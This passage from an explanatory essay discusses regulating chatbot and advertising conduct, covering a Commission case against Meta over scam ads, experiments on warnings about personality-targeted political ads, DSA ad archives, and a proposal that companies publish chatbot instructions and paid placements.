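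In a recent case against Meta, regulators used rules about conduct to address a harm that does not depend on data. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission accused the company of failing to protect users from scam ads, which had appeared billions of times in the EU (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission's suggested remedies include verifying advertisers, making it easier to report scams in bulk and training reviewers. Meta can still reply before the Commission decides.

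Rules about a chatbot's conduct are harder to write than rules about data. A company either meets a deadline for deleting chats or misses it, but a conduct rule can't simply ban tailoring, because good advice also uses what the person has said. A shop assistant who suggests a wider shoe because of what a customer told her is both tailoring and helping. A rule can't sensibly forbid a chatbot to be convincing either, so it has to forbid particular acts, such as lying, disparaging a better product or hiding that a recommendation was paid for.

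### What warnings can and cannot do

Disclosure is the mildest conduct rule and the one companies accept most readily. In the e-book experiment, a warning and "Sponsored" labels made no statistically significant difference to what people chose. Carrella and colleagues tested warnings about tailoring itself in three experiments with British political ads.

The researchers selected people who scored in the top or bottom 30% for openness to experience, and used a language model to pick real Facebook ads whose text suited one end of the scale or the other. Each person rated 15 ads, without images or the advertiser's name. Ten of the ads matched the person's personality and five did not. A pop-up appeared over a random five of the matching ads. In the later experiments, the pop-up explained that the ad seemed "written in a style tailored to appeal to you", probably because of psychological microtargeting.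 It stayed on screen until the person closed it.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2a | Experiment 2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 666 | 432 | 669 |
| Rating of unmatched ads (1 to 5) | 2.47 | 2.59 | 2.65 |
| Matched ads | 2.68 | 2.74 | 2.84 |
| Matched ads with a warning | 2.66 | 2.71 | 2.76 |
| Share of the advantage that the warning removed | 12% | 22% | 37% |

The last row is the ratio of the two effects as estimated by the researchers' statistical models. These estimates differ slightly from the rounded averages in the rows above. The warning's effect was statistically significant only in the third experiment, and barely (P = 0.046). That was the only experiment whose participants had not taken part in the team's earlier studies.

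Carrella and colleagues conclude that the warning made no practical difference, because its effect was smaller than 0.126 points in every experiment. That threshold is too generous, because matching an ad to someone's personality was itself worth only 0.15 to 0.22 points. A warning could have removed more than half of that advantage and still counted as making no difference. The results show convincingly that warnings do not remove the whole advantage of tailoring, but they leave open whether a warning removes a modest part of it. A simple average of the three experiments suggests that it removes about a quarter.

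The warning may have been weaker because participants knew that the researchers had matched the ads using answers they had given willingly in earlier surveys, and people object less to that than to covert tracking. Some may also have taken the pop-up as a recommendation, since it told them that the ad suited them. The experiments measured ratings, so they can't show whether a warning would lead people to click on an ad or share it less often.

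Disclosure can be useful even if it doesn't change the reader's mind. A campaign that promises lower fuel taxes to drivers and higher ones to cyclists relies on neither group seeing the other's ad. Under the DSA, very large platforms and search engines must keep a public archive of the ads they show, including who paid and the main criteria for targeting, so a rival or a journalist can find the contradiction. Carrella and colleagues add that warnings may make people more aware of the technology and build support for regulating it.

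Disclosure can also teach people to recognise tailored messages. In *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising*, researchers told participants about their own personalities before showing them ads, and this made them better at spotting the ads aimed at them. The study did not measure whether those ads became less persuasive.

An archive of ads would miss most of what a chatbot does, because every conversation is different and only the two parties see it. Publishing the conversations would violate the privacy that data limits are meant to protect. A company could instead publish the instructions it gives the chatbot and the payments it takes from sellers. A regulator would learn more from an instruction to favour sponsored books than from a thousand transcripts, and customers' conversations would stay private.
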